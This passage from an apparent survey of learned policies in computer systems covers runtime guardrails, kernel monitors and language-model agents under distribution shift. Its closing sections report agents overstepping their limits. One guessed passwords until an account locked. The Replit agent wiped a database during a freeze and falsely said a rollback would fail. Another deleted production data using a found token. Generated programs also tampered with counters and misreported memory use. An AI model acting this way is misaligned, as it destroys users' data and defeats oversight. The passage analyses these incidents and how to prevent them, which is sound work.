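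Instead of using separate experts, an agent can store old experience and keep training on it. Hamadanian and colleagues tried four versions of this approach with a different learning algorithm. A small store lost the data from older workloads. A large one contained so much old data that the agent learned a new workload poorly. Combining the two worked when a new workload appeared, but failed when an old one returned after a long absence. Keeping a separate store for each workload worked well when an old workload returned, but less well when a new one appeared. None of the four was reliable under every workload schedule, whereas separate experts were.

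Learning on live traffic is still slow. With the paper's settings, an agent needs more than 700,000 decisions to learn one workload. At two decisions a second, that takes over four days, and the agent explores for most of that time. If a kind of workload lasts an afternoon and never returns, the agent experiments on users who never benefit from what it learns.

### Real traffic and the change detector

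The design depends on recognising when the workload has changed. Standard change-point detectors do this without knowledge of the particular system. They learn to predict how the system will respond and signal a change when the predictions keep failing. Hamadanian and colleagues tested one such method, Model-Based Change-point Detection (MBCD), on two traffic recordings. With its default settings, it created hundreds of experts. Even after they tuned it to create about as many as their own design, it failed to separate the workloads.

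One recording changed smoothly over a day, so it had no abrupt change for MBCD to detect. The other switched between quiet and busy periods too often to satisfy MBCD's assumption that each workload lasts for some minimum time. MBCD started new experts more or less at random. The system's response was also noisy in both cases, so a failed prediction was weak evidence that the workload had changed.

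The hand-designed detector did better because the researchers had specified what it should measure. On the smooth recording, the full design's tail latency was 22% better on average than a single network's with the same safety monitor, and at some points twice as good. The single network had stopped exploring during a period of medium traffic, and it did best at that level. On the jumpy recording, it did well in busy periods and poorly in quiet ones, because the much longer response times in busy periods dominated its training.

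These comparisons probably overstate the hand-designed detector's advantage. The researchers fitted it to the same recording they tested it on, so it had information about traffic that a live detector would not yet have seen. MBCD also used a different learning algorithm, which may account for some of its poor results. MBCD's failure is useful evidence about real traffic, but one method and two recordings cannot show that generic detectors fail everywhere. In the scheduled tests, performance did not suffer when the hand-designed detector misclassified 10% of the traffic.

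Hamadanian and colleagues also applied the design to simulated video streaming, with five artificial groups of users. Separate experts nearly matched agents trained for each group and beat the buffer-based rule, which a single network did not. To explore safely, the agent at first chooses bitrates only when the buffer is nearly full, but the system reports a lower buffer level to it. The agent thus learns to handle a low buffer while the viewer still has plenty of video in reserve. This works because a video buffer is easy to predict. A load balancer would need an equally good model of its queues to use this method.

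### AWARE keeps the old rules in control at first

Engineers can keep a new agent away from users until it is reasonably good, instead of catching bad experiments as they happen. *AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) does this for autoscaling, which adjusts an application's computing resources as demand changes. The agent sets the number of copies of the application and each copy's processor and memory limits. It runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing applications across many machines.

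The agent's reward is

r = α × S × n + (1 − α) × U,

where n is the number of resources and U is the sum of the fractions of them in use. S is 1 if the application meets its service target, such as answering 99% of requests within 100 ms. If the application takes 200 ms instead, S is 0.5. The weight α determines how much the target matters. With two resources and α = 0.5, meeting the target while using 40% of each earns 1.4. Taking twice the permitted time while using 95% of each earns 1.45. An agent with that weight would learn to miss the target, so the choice of α is itself a safety decision.

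Qiu and colleagues first measured how an existing agent, FIRM, behaves without protection. They ran 16 types of application on a five-machine public-cloud cluster, using recorded demand from Microsoft Azure. Although the paper's full title includes the word "production", these were controlled tests on real software. Moving a trained agent to a different application reduced its reward by 45.6% on average, and the agent needed about 230 training episodes to recover. When demand for the same application changed from low to high, the reward fell by 21.8%.

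The agent performed much worse early in training. Kubernetes's own rules missed the service target five times per 100 episodes, and the table shows the untrained agent's misses as a multiple of that rate.

| Training episodes | Missed targets, compared with the rules |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56 times as many |
| 101–200 | 22 times as many |
| 201–300 | 13 times as many |
| 301–400 | 10 times as many |

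That is about 500 misses in total, compared with 20 for the rules. The agent also left more processor time and memory idle than the rules did.

AWARE therefore starts with the rules in control. It records each situation, the rules' action and the resulting reward, and the agent trains on these records without acting on the application. A second model keeps the agent close to actions that appear in the records, because a neural network can badly overestimate the value of untried actions. When the agent performs as well as the rules, it takes over and continues to learn from its own actions. Once its rewards are high and steady enough, AWARE stops the training and only uses the learned policy.

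This start-up phase reduced missed targets during training by a factor of 16.9 and raised processor use by 47.5% and memory use by 39.2%. If the factor applies to all 400 episodes in the table, the agent would still miss the target about 30 times, compared with 20 for the rules. The extra misses are a small drawback for getting a trained agent, though perhaps not for a hospital or a payment system. The agent's takeover from the rules is also risky, because until then its performance is only estimated from what happened under the rules.

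AWARE detects later shifts by monitoring the agent's rewards. If their average falls too low or they vary too much, the agent resumes training on the live application, unless the operator has chosen to have the rules take over during retraining. This method needs no hand-designed description of the workload, but it reacts only after performance has suffered. It also can't distinguish a bad policy from demand too high for any policy to handle, since either can lower the reward.

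To shorten retraining, a second neural network summarises how an application responds to resources and how its demand varies. The agent uses this summary to treat a new application like similar ones from its training. With the summary, the agent adapted 5.5 times as fast as with the earlier method of starting from a previously trained network. Qiu and colleagues note that this relies on the new application resembling some of those in training. The method is therefore likely to help least with unfamiliar applications, which need the most help.

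### Readable code instead of a neural network

Engineers could avoid many of these problems by deploying a short program that people can read, as Facebook did when it replaced its bitrate network with a formula. The best hand-written rule in the Decima tests is also a formula. It gives job i a share of the executors equal to

Tᵢ^α / Σ Tⱼ^α,

where T is the total work in a job. Suppose a cluster has 50 executors and two jobs, one with four times as much work as the other. With α = 0, each job gets 25 executors. With α = −1, the smaller job gets 40 and the larger one gets 10. An engineer can work out what the formula will do on any day, including one unlike any in the past.

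Mao and colleagues chose the best α separately for each experiment, and it was usually about −1. This gave the rule an advantage it would not have in use, where engineers must choose α before they see the jobs. Decima still beat the rule by 21%, so a company that prefers the rule gives up some speed.

Language models can now search for rules that work better than handwritten ones. In a typical search, the model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The title of *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) reflects the enthusiasm for this approach. The most prominent system, AlphaEvolve, is a closed-source coding agent announced in 2025. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun it on other workloads to see how well its rules hold up, and *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source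 system, could be compared only with AlphaEvolve's reported results.

A generated program can overfit like a neural network, because the search keeps whatever scores best on the test workload. If requests normally take 10 ms, a search might produce the rule "send a copy after 30 ms". On a service whose requests normally take 50 ms, this rule would copy every request and could overload the servers. A reviewer can see the number 30 in the program and ask where it came from, which is an advantage over a neural network. This advantage shrinks as programs get longer, and a program with 40 such numbers may be no easier to judge than a small network.

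The Decima experiments show that relying on a simulator can also lead to choosing the wrong readable rule. Mao and colleagues compared the tuned formula with a rule that gives every executor to the shortest job. The shortest-job rule performed better in a simplified simulator, where executors start instantly and extra ones always help. On the real cluster, it performed worse than even an equal split, and its backlog kept growing when jobs arrived continuously. A search that scored programs in the simplified simulator would have ranked the shortest-job rule higher, and nothing in the rule's code would have looked wrong.

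Generated rules therefore need the same tests under shift as learned policies. Schaarschmidt (2020), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning in computer systems*, attributes the scarcity of reinforcement learning in real data systems partly to the lack of shared standards for such tests. He proposes adding randomness one step at a time, so that engineers can see which kind of variation causes a failure. They could test a generated hedging rule first on the traffic used in the search, then on another day's traffic from the same service, and finally on traffic from a different service. A rule that passes the first test but fails the second has overfitted to one day's traffic, while a rule that fails only the third may still be safe to use on the service it was made for.

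## Guardrails for learned policies in operating systems and cloud servers

Tests before release cannot cover every program a server will later run, so engineers also need runtime monitors. These are especially important in the operating system, where one bad policy can slow every program on the machine. Microsoft has built a framework of such monitors for agents on its cloud servers, and university researchers have proposed a more general version for the operating system. The main results come from small controlled tests rather than production use.

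### Why kernels are a hard setting

The kernel, the central part of an operating system, decides which program runs on each processor core, what to keep in fast memory and where to send each disk request. Many of these decisions must take only microseconds, whereas a database can spend a few milliseconds planning a query that runs for seconds. Suppose a read from a solid-state disk takes 100 microseconds, and a neural network needs 10 microseconds to choose the disk. The network's choices must shorten the average read by more than 10% to bring any benefit. A monitor that runs at every decision adds its own delay, so the network must save even more time.

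Programs also compete for the same resources. The Learning Directed Operating System (LDOS) project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, aims to build an operating system around learned policies. *LDOS*, an article by the project's members for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, describes a robot whose navigation program works well alone. When an object-detection program starts, navigation misses its deadlines and fails, even though the robot has ample hardware. Ordinary scheduling rules caused this failure, but a learned scheduler trained on the navigation program alone would face the same change in conditions.

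Different parts of a kernel can work against each other too. One part of Linux saves memory by merging identical pages (small blocks of memory), while another tries to keep each page near the processor that uses it. The merging code doesn't take placement into account, so it can leave a merged page far from a processor that uses it. A learned policy can also change the conditions under which another was trained. For example, if a new agent moves pages to slower memory, programs may send disk requests at different times, which is a distribution shift for a disk model trained before the change.

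Hand-written kernel policies can also fail badly. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that Linux may take up to half a second to allocate a large page. They add that people hold learned policies, like driverless cars, to a stricter standard. That seems reasonable, because engineers often cannot recreate the exact inputs that led a neural network to a bad decision.

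### SOL's three agents

Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, counted 77 management programs on the servers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. None of them learned on the server itself, but the researchers judged that 35% could benefit from doing so. A program that must decide within milliseconds, for example, cannot wait for a central model to answer over the network. They built SOL as a framework for such agents and used it to make three:

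- SmartOverclock sets the processor speed of a virtual machine (a customer's share of a server) to 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz every second. It uses Q-learning, a simple form of RL that estimates the total reward of each action in each state.
- SmartHarvest predicts every 25 milliseconds how many processor cores customers will need, and lends the idle ones to another virtual machine. It is a supervised classifier.
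- SmartMemory finds rarely used data that can move to slower memory. It uses a bandit to decide how often to check each region of memory for use.

SmartOverclock is therefore the only full RL agent of the three. It also experiments on live work by choosing a random speed 10% of the time. Each experiment does little harm because it lasts a second and the server can run safely at all three speeds.

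### How SOL checks an agent

SOL runs every agent as two separate loops. The first collects data, updates the model and makes predictions, and the second acts on those predictions. Management programs have lower priority than customers' work, so the first loop may get no processor time when the server is busy. The second loop needs much less computation and can still take a safe action during such a delay.

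The developer must write a check on the input data. SmartOverclock discards impossible readings, such as more instructions per second than the processor can execute. SmartHarvest also discards some correct readings. If it has left a customer four cores and the customer uses all four, it discards the reading because the customer may have needed exactly four or many more. An agent that learned from such readings would leave customers too few cores, which would produce more readings of the same kind.

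A separate check covers the model. SmartOverclock compares the reward it gets at higher speeds with the reward it would expect at normal speed. If the average difference over the last ten seconds falls below a threshold, SOL ignores the model's choices and uses normal speed. The agent still tries random speeds, which gives the model a chance to recover. SmartMemory checks a random 10% of memory regions as often as possible and counts how many uses the model's slower schedule would have missed. If it would have missed more than 25%, SOL switches to a cautious default that moves only the least used 5% of regions. Both agents use some resources to measure an alternative, which lets them detect silent failures.

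Every prediction also has an expiry time. SmartOverclock returns to normal speed if it receives no valid prediction within five seconds, and SmartHarvest gives back all the borrowed cores after 100 milliseconds without one.

Finally, SOL checks the effect on the server without inspecting the model. SmartHarvest measures how long customers' programs wait for a core, and stops lending cores if they wait too long. Wang and colleagues call this kind of check "a lagging indicator", because customers have already waited by the time it reacts. SOL also requires a clean-up function, so that an engineer who knows nothing about an agent can stop it and restore the server.

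The guardrails added little code to SmartHarvest, which grew from 1,900 lines to 1,990 in the SOL version, but the developers still had to decide what to check and where to set the limits.

### Faults on a test server

Wang and colleagues tested the checks on a single server, mostly by injecting faults. Latency in the table is the 99th percentile.

| Agent and fault | Without the check | With the check |
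|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock: model always picks the top speed for disk-bound work | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock: prediction arrives 30 seconds late, after work has stopped | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| SmartHarvest: model learns from readings with all cores in use | Up to 40% higher latency | Well under 10% higher |
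| SmartMemory: use of memory keeps changing | Meets its target 66% of the time | Meets its target 90% of the time |

The improvements are large, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the checks. The invalid readings were outside the possible range, so a range check was bound to catch them. A faulty counter that reported half the true value would pass the same check.

The test of the broken SmartOverclock model also shows that a fault can stay hidden under some workloads. When the server ran a storage program that always benefits from the top speed, the broken model did as well as a working one. The fault would start to waste power only when the workload changed.

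SmartMemory's test is the closest to a real distribution shift because it left the model intact and alternated the workload between 150 seconds of activity and 80 seconds of sleep. SmartMemory's target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. With only the check on the server's behaviour, the agent recovered immediately from two sudden violations of this target but took several minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate. With the model check added, SOL stopped using the bad predictions before they could cause that longer violation. Even with every check, SmartMemory missed its target 10% of the time.

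### Six properties and four actions

Each SOL check belongs to one agent. Saxena and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for a kernel, where several learned policies may together determine whether a program gets processor time. Orca's protection is also narrow, because it relies on keeping CUBIC underneath the agent, which works only for congestion control. Saxena and colleagues propose guardrails that each pair a property the system should have with an action to take when the property fails. Their six kinds of property cover inputs, outputs and system behaviour.

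| What the monitor observes | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of recent inputs match those in training |
| Outputs | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Measurement noise barely changes a sending rate |
| Outputs | Decisions stay within legal limits | A program never gets more memory than is available |
| System behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A cache policy does better than removing items at random |
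| System behaviour | The policy saves more time than it uses | A disk model's computing time is less than the time it saves |
| System behaviour | All programs get fair treatment | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Some guardrail conditions are much easier to check than others. Comparing a memory request with the available memory takes one instruction. Comparing a cache policy with random removal takes more work, because the monitor has to estimate how well random removal would have done, for example by simulating it on a sample of requests. A check that each input is in its usual range can miss a new combination of those inputs.

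The four actions differ in how much they interfere:

- Report records the inputs and the state of the system for engineers to study. It suits early warnings, such as a slow drift in the inputs.
- Replace hands the decision to a fallback, usually the kernel's existing rule. Such rules need little history, so they can often take over immediately.
- Retrain starts training on newer data. This happens offline, so something else must protect the system in the meantime.
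- Deprioritise lowers the priority of other tasks or stops them to free resources, as Linux already does when memory runs out. Saxena and colleagues recommend it only where no fallback is feasible.

Linux has had a built-in system for monitoring kernel behaviour since version 6.0, but it responds to a violation only by logging a message or halting the machine, according to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026). When the problem is a slow disk, replacing or retraining the policy is more useful than either response. The paper's tool, which deals with security rules, separates points in the kernel where a monitor can block an action from points where it can only observe. The same distinction limits guardrails. A monitor could refuse an impossible memory request before it takes effect, but it can detect a slow disk read only after the read.

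Saxena and colleagues want kernel developers to write guardrails in a short notation, which a tool compiles into monitors. A monitor can be an eBPF program, which Linux checks for safety before running it inside the kernel, or a kernel module, an extension that becomes part of the kernel. The researchers' slides still list smooth compilation as an open problem, so the framework is closer to a design with a first demonstration than to a finished tool.

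### A guardrail for LinnOS

The demonstration uses LinnOS, which predicts whether a solid-state disk will handle a request quickly or slowly. Its inputs are the number of waiting requests and the speed of recent ones. If it predicts that a request will be slow, it withdraws the request and sends it to another disk that holds a copy of the data. LinnOS is a supervised classifier, so the demonstration tests the monitoring method but does not show an RL failure.

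The guardrail watches for false submits, which are requests that LinnOS expected to be fast but that turned out slow. In full, with comments added, it is:

```
guardrail low-false-submit {
  trigger: { TIMER(start_time, 1e9) },          // every second (a billion nanoseconds)
  rule:    { LOAD(false_submit_rate) <= 0.05 }, // allow at most 5% false submits
  action:  { SAVE(ml_enabled, false) }          // otherwise, switch the model off
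}
```

LinnOS saves its current rate of false submits in a store that all guardrails can read. Once a second, the monitor reads this rate and, if it is above 5%, sets `ml_enabled` to false. LinnOS checks this value before it uses a prediction, so the default Linux policy then handles every request. Because the trigger is separate from the rule, a developer could make the same check whenever a particular kernel function runs.

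In the demonstration, the rate passed 5% partway through and the guardrail switched the model off. The failure had produced no error, only slower requests. Afterwards, the average request time was lower than with an unprotected LinnOS. Saxena and colleagues show this in a graph but don't give the size of the improvement. The average is also weak evidence about the slowest requests, which LinnOS is meant to avoid.

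The demonstration also doesn't establish what caused the false submits. A change in workload is a plausible cause. Saxena and colleagues explain in their slides that LinnOS trains on the request times of the current workload, and that a new workload can move the boundary between fast and slow requests.

The reason for the improvement is also unclear. If the default policy sends every request to its original disk, switching off the model cannot prevent false submits, because those requests still go to the same slow disk. The time saved must then come from something else, such as not running the model or no longer redirecting requests that would have been fast. So the false-submit rate may be a useful sign that the model is unreliable, but it may not measure the harm that the fallback removes.

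### Thresholds, delays and poor fallbacks

Someone has to choose the 5% limit. Suppose 2% of requests are normally slow. A model that always predicts "fast" is useless, but it passes with a false-submit rate of 2%. If a heavier workload makes 10% of requests slow and a model identifies 40% of them, its false-submit rate is 6%, so the guardrail switches it off even though it was helping. Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically based on how the system behaves. Limits learned in a quiet month could still be too tight when the workload grows.

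A check on behaviour also reacts late. If a disk handles 100,000 requests a second and the false-submit rate jumps to 20%, up to 20,000 slow requests can pass in the second before the next check. Checking at every request would catch the problem sooner but delay each one.

The guardrail has no rule for switching the model back on. One would be fairly easy to add for LinnOS, because the model could keep making predictions while the system ignored them, and each prediction could be checked against the request's outcome. An RL agent is harder to reassess this way. SmartOverclock, for example, can find out whether a higher speed would help only by trying it, so SOL lets it keep experimenting after its model fails a check.

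The fallback isn't always good either. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran 17 caching rules on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and no rule was best on even half of them. They also tested Uniform Progress, the leading hand-written rule for deciding when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. In simulation, it cost more than a simple greedy rule in 52% of cases. A guardrail that replaces a failing policy with a familiar rule may therefore make things worse unless engineers have tested that rule under the same conditions.

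A malicious program could exploit automatic retraining by repeatedly changing how it uses the disk, so that the guardrail starts one training run after another. Saxena and colleagues say that retraining needs protection against such abuse. Limiting how often the model retrains would help, but it would also delay the response to a genuine shift. The attacker might not need to trigger retraining at all, since pushing the false-submit rate above 5% would switch off the model for every program on the machine.

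Guardrails can also interfere with each other. The slides list lowering the priority of the kernel process that frees memory as a possible action for LinnOS, because this reduces disk requests. Memory might then run short, and a guardrail for memory could raise the priority again. Saxena and colleagues warn that such loops could make a system alternate between violations, and they leave the problem open.

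### Why a proof still needs a monitor

A proof relies on a description of the surrounding system. For an operating system, that description is hard to write and only approximate, so Saxena and colleagues argue that monitoring is necessary even after a proof. Several of them also worked on Canopy, for which Yang and colleagues claim certificates only over "large subsets of the input space".

A monitor could check the assumptions behind the proofs about the toy sender from the section on congestion control. One proof covers delay ratios between 1.5 and 3, and another assumes that the ratio rises by at least 0.1 whenever the sender doesn't slow down. Both conditions can be tested with simple comparisons. If either fails, the proof that depends on it no longer applies and CUBIC can take over. The range check can run before the sender acts, so it doesn't have to wait for harm. Its limits come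 directly from the proof, so engineers don't have to guess a threshold like LinnOS's 5%.

### Newer work on safer policies

LDOS researchers have also worked on making policies work together. SIGOPS's article describes UNUM, a 2026 system in which congestion control and video bitrate selection share one neural network that summarises the state of the connection. This could stop the two policies from acting on conflicting estimates of the same link, but an error in the shared summary on an unfamiliar network would affect both.

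The strongest claim from production comes from *ProtoRAIL*, a Microsoft paper on a policy for promising customers more processor cores in total than a server has. This works as long as customers don't all need their cores at once. The policy learns by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and a separate module uses human knowledge to make it less risky. The paper reports that risk fell by a factor of about 90 or more, based on experiments and on deployments in an internal Microsoft cloud service.

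Vulcan replaces the neural network with a short program that a language model writes. Dwivedula and colleagues first let a coding agent edit a cache simulator freely. Four of its ten programs changed counters that they should only have read, and another contained a memory error that the tests didn't trigger. In a separate automated search, the best program reported using 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. The simulated cache therefore held more items than it should have, which inflated the program's score.

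Vulcan avoids these problems by having the language model write only a small decision function in a restricted language. The language has no pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops, so every valid program avoids memory errors and eventually finishes, provided the trusted library code it calls does too. In simulation, Vulcan's caching programs beat all nine existing policies in two of 32 settings and ranked among the top three in 13.

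Dwivedula and colleagues' best evidence under changed conditions comes from a program that decides which pages belong in fast memory. They developed it with one workload on emulated hardware, then ran it unchanged on real hardware. It beat the hand-written policy ARMS by 14.2% on the original workload and matched it on the others. In a simulated test of cheap cloud machines, the savings were nearly 4.9 times those of Uniform Progress, but the search for that policy had used a sample of the same test cases.

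The language's guarantees don't cover the quality of decisions. A caching program can be free of memory errors and still remove the wrong items after the traffic changes. Dwivedula and colleagues leave open what should trigger the search for a new program. A guardrail on the cache's hit rate could trigger it, though someone would again have to choose the threshold.

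## Language-model agents that operate databases and servers

Vulcan lets a language model write one small decision function, but companies also let language models operate computers directly by typing commands, clicking on screens and calling hosting services' interfaces. Developers now routinely train such models with reinforcement learning on computer tasks, so distribution shift affects them too, and their mistakes can destroy data instead of delaying it. The training results below come from emulated phones and controlled tests on real software, and the two incidents happened in live use.

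### From a short list to any command

Pensieve picks one of six bitrates, and Bao picks one of a few dozen hint sets. A language model instead writes its action as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token command has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but some would read a table and others would delete it. Engineers can't test them all, and a network with billions of parameters is far too large for the solvers that checked Aurora.

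People also give these agents their goals in words. Aurora's reward is a formula over throughput, delay and loss, while a request to fix a test server leaves out most of what the person cares about, such as keeping the real server running. *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a talk by a researcher at Amazon AGI Lab, gives the example of an agent that submits an expense report correctly but also sends the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter.

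Some actions are also irreversible. A bad query plan returns the right rows late, but wrongly deleted rows can be recovered only if someone kept a copy.

### How the training works

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a score R. Training then makes the actions in that attempt more or less likely in proportion to

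A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the successes get A = 1.73 and the failures get −0.58. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The score reflects only what the program checks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large coding model on 1,000 changes to existing software and 700 command-line tasks. For the software changes, the score was the fraction of new requirements met, but it dropped to zero if any test of existing behaviour failed, so an agent that met all 12 requirements but broke one of 100 old features would score zero. The command-line tasks had no such tests, so deleting a file did not lower the agent's score unless one of the task's criteria covered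 that file.

### Unfamiliar apps on a phone

In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such training carries over to new conditions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate an emulated Android phone by reading screenshots and then tapping or typing. The model received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. They ran the training three times, for 500 steps each, and held something different out of the training data each time.

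| What was new in the test | Test tasks | Gain in success rate from RL |
|---|---|---|
| Details, such as the name of a contact | 234 | 21.8 points |
| The kind of task, in a familiar app | 54 | 15.7 points |
| The app | 48 | 8.3 points |

Training still helped on new apps, but much less, with a gain of about four of the 48 tasks. On new apps and new kinds of task, the test results levelled off early while the success rate in training kept rising, so longer training of the same sort would probably not have closed the gap. A different RL algorithm gave almost the same pattern.

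A little practice in the new apps added about as much as the original training had. When Gu and colleagues gave the model eight practice tasks per new app and 50 more training steps, a separate copy for each app gained 10.4 points and a single shared copy gained 6.3. This kind of practice is easy on an emulator, where a failed attempt does no harm and a script checks the result. On a company's production database, a failed attempt can do damage, and there is no script to check the result. An app also doesn't stay familiar, because software updates and redesigns keep changing its screens, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes.

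### A changed interface for coding agents

A coding agent works through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, returns their results and controls when it stops. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model trained in only one harness can learn that harness's conventions instead of the task. For example, the model may come to depend on the order in which the harness presents past messages, or on being told when to pause and reflect.

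Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tried the obvious remedy of training in several harnesses. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on recorded attempts at 183 tasks in four harnesses, and compared two ways of grouping the scores. Averaged over the four harnesses, the model solved 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points more of the 500 test problems than before RL, depending on the grouping. In a fifth harness, which it had never used, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The choice of harness mattered far more than the training, with success rates averaging 2.1% in the worst of the four and 9.3% in the best.

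This is weak evidence that RL fails to transfer, because there was hardly any gain to transfer. Mehta and colleagues started with a much stronger model and got much larger gains, including in two harnesses not used in training. In one, the success rate on 89 command-line tasks rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. In the other, the model completed five of 20 very long projects, up from one before training. Six successes would split at least that unevenly by chance about one time in five, but the improvement across all the test sets combined was statistically significant.

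Mehta and colleagues ran each test once, and their training data came from the task collections of their employer, Surge AI. They took the 67.4% from another organisation's measurements. On a different benchmark, they measured the untrained model at 4.5 points below its published score, so part of a gain can come from who ran the test, but a difference of 14.6 points is hard to explain that way. Transfer between harnesses seems possible for a strong model trained on varied tasks, but an operator who changes the harness should test the agent again. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reaches a similar view after training one model in three harnesses, though it could not isolate a cause.

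### Unfamiliar faults on a cluster

In *AOI*, the study closest to server operation, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that diagnoses and repairs faults in applications on live Kubernetes test clusters. For the results in the table, they trained its planning component, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 23 tasks, and the test had 63 others. Another language model scored each proposed step separately during training, so this setup is closer to a contextual bandit than to full reinforcement learning.

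| Task | Test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that there is a fault | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate the faulty component | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Find the root cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair the fault | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The drop in locating faults amounts to one task, so it may be noise. Repair had little chance to improve because Yang and colleagues did not train the component that writes the repair commands. But the gap between detecting and locating faults is much too large to be noise. The trained agent usually detected that something was wrong but usually couldn't locate it, which is dangerous when an agent is allowed to make repairs.

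The test was also easier than the paper claims. The paper describes the fault types in training and testing as completely separate, but by its own counts 15 of the 63 test tasks involve fault types from training. It also gives conflicting explanations for the poor results in locating faults, blaming too much exploration in one passage and stopping too early in another.

### An expired login

All these studies count completed tasks, which gives little information about what an agent does when it gets stuck. Mishra describes a case from an early training run in which the agent had to enter $1,847.22 in an expense form and submit it. It did so correctly, but the session had expired and a login page appeared. The agent guessed passwords until it locked the account. It wrote in its reasoning that it could "still resolve this without handoff".

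One demonstration doesn't show how often this happens, but one would expect it when agents are rewarded for finishing and not penalised for wrong guesses. Mishra proposes training agents in realistic simulations with expired sessions, pop-ups and slow pages, and penalising mishandled credentials and excessive retries during the task. The penalties seem right, but realism may matter less than it appears. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on a simple grid puzzle transferred to a simulated science environment better than training on a more realistic household simulation did.

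Unfamiliar screens can make agents less safe as well as less successful. When *RealGUINoise* (2026) disturbed the interfaces used by already-trained agents, the safety score of Claude Computer Use fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry company SaaStr, was building an application with the programming platform Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. The application's live database held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

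According to Lemkin, the agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database. In the messages he published, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

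### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data, which nobody had asked it to touch. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match.

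According to Crane, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. A single call deleted the production volume and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest separate backup was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the call so that deletions take effect only after a delay.

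### Were these generalisation failures?

Calling either case a generalisation failure requires evidence that the situation differed from training in a way that mattered, and that the agent behaves well without that difference. Neither account provides this evidence. Outsiders don't know how often the models encountered mismatched credentials or change freezes in training, or what score they got for stopping to ask.

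The PocketOS case fits the pattern. Like Mishra's browser agent, the PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem in the middle of a task and kept going with whatever access it could find. It stayed competent throughout, so it may have misgeneralised its goal and pursued removing the obstacle instead. But it may equally have made a factual mistake about which volume belonged to staging, and models make such mistakes in familiar settings too.

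Excessive permissions explain more of the damage in both cases than unclear instructions do. Replit's agent could write to the live database during a freeze, and the PocketOS token could delete volumes although it was meant for managing domains. Both deletions went ahead without a person confirming them. In Replit's case, at least, the instruction to freeze changes was explicit, but it existed only as text in a long conversation, and the agent may have failed to apply it.

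These explanations are compatible. Permissions and the lack of confirmation explain why a bad choice could do so much harm, while a generalisation failure would explain why the agent made it. The agent's own account is weak evidence, because a model that writes that it panicked is producing a plausible explanation afterwards. Repeated runs in a copy of the system would be much better evidence.

| Explanation | What repeated runs should show |
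|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | With the same permissions and instructions, the agent tries to delete data much more often in the unusual situation than in ones like its training |
| Excessive permissions | A narrower token prevents the damage, though the agent tries as often as before |
| Missing confirmation | A person who sees the request in time rejects it |
| Unclear instructions | The agent rarely tries once the request states what it must not touch |

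Testing the model as it was before and after its RL training would also show whether that training contributed. Such tests need many runs. If the agent deletes data in one run out of 1,000, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Only the developers have the training records and the earlier versions of the model, so a user like Crane cannot do this alone.

### Narrow permissions and working copies

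Operators can adopt some protections before the answer is known, because they work whatever the agent decides. One is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. A token limited to managing domains would have left PocketOS's data intact.

AOI applies the same principle to its components. The planner cannot run commands. A second component can run only read-only commands, and a third can make changes, but only with commands on an approved list. AOI solved 58.1% of 86 tasks, while an earlier system without this separation solved 43.0% using the same small language model. Yang and colleagues conclude that restrictions make agents more capable, because an agent can investigate freely when it can't break anything. That is plausible, but AOI also manages its memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions.

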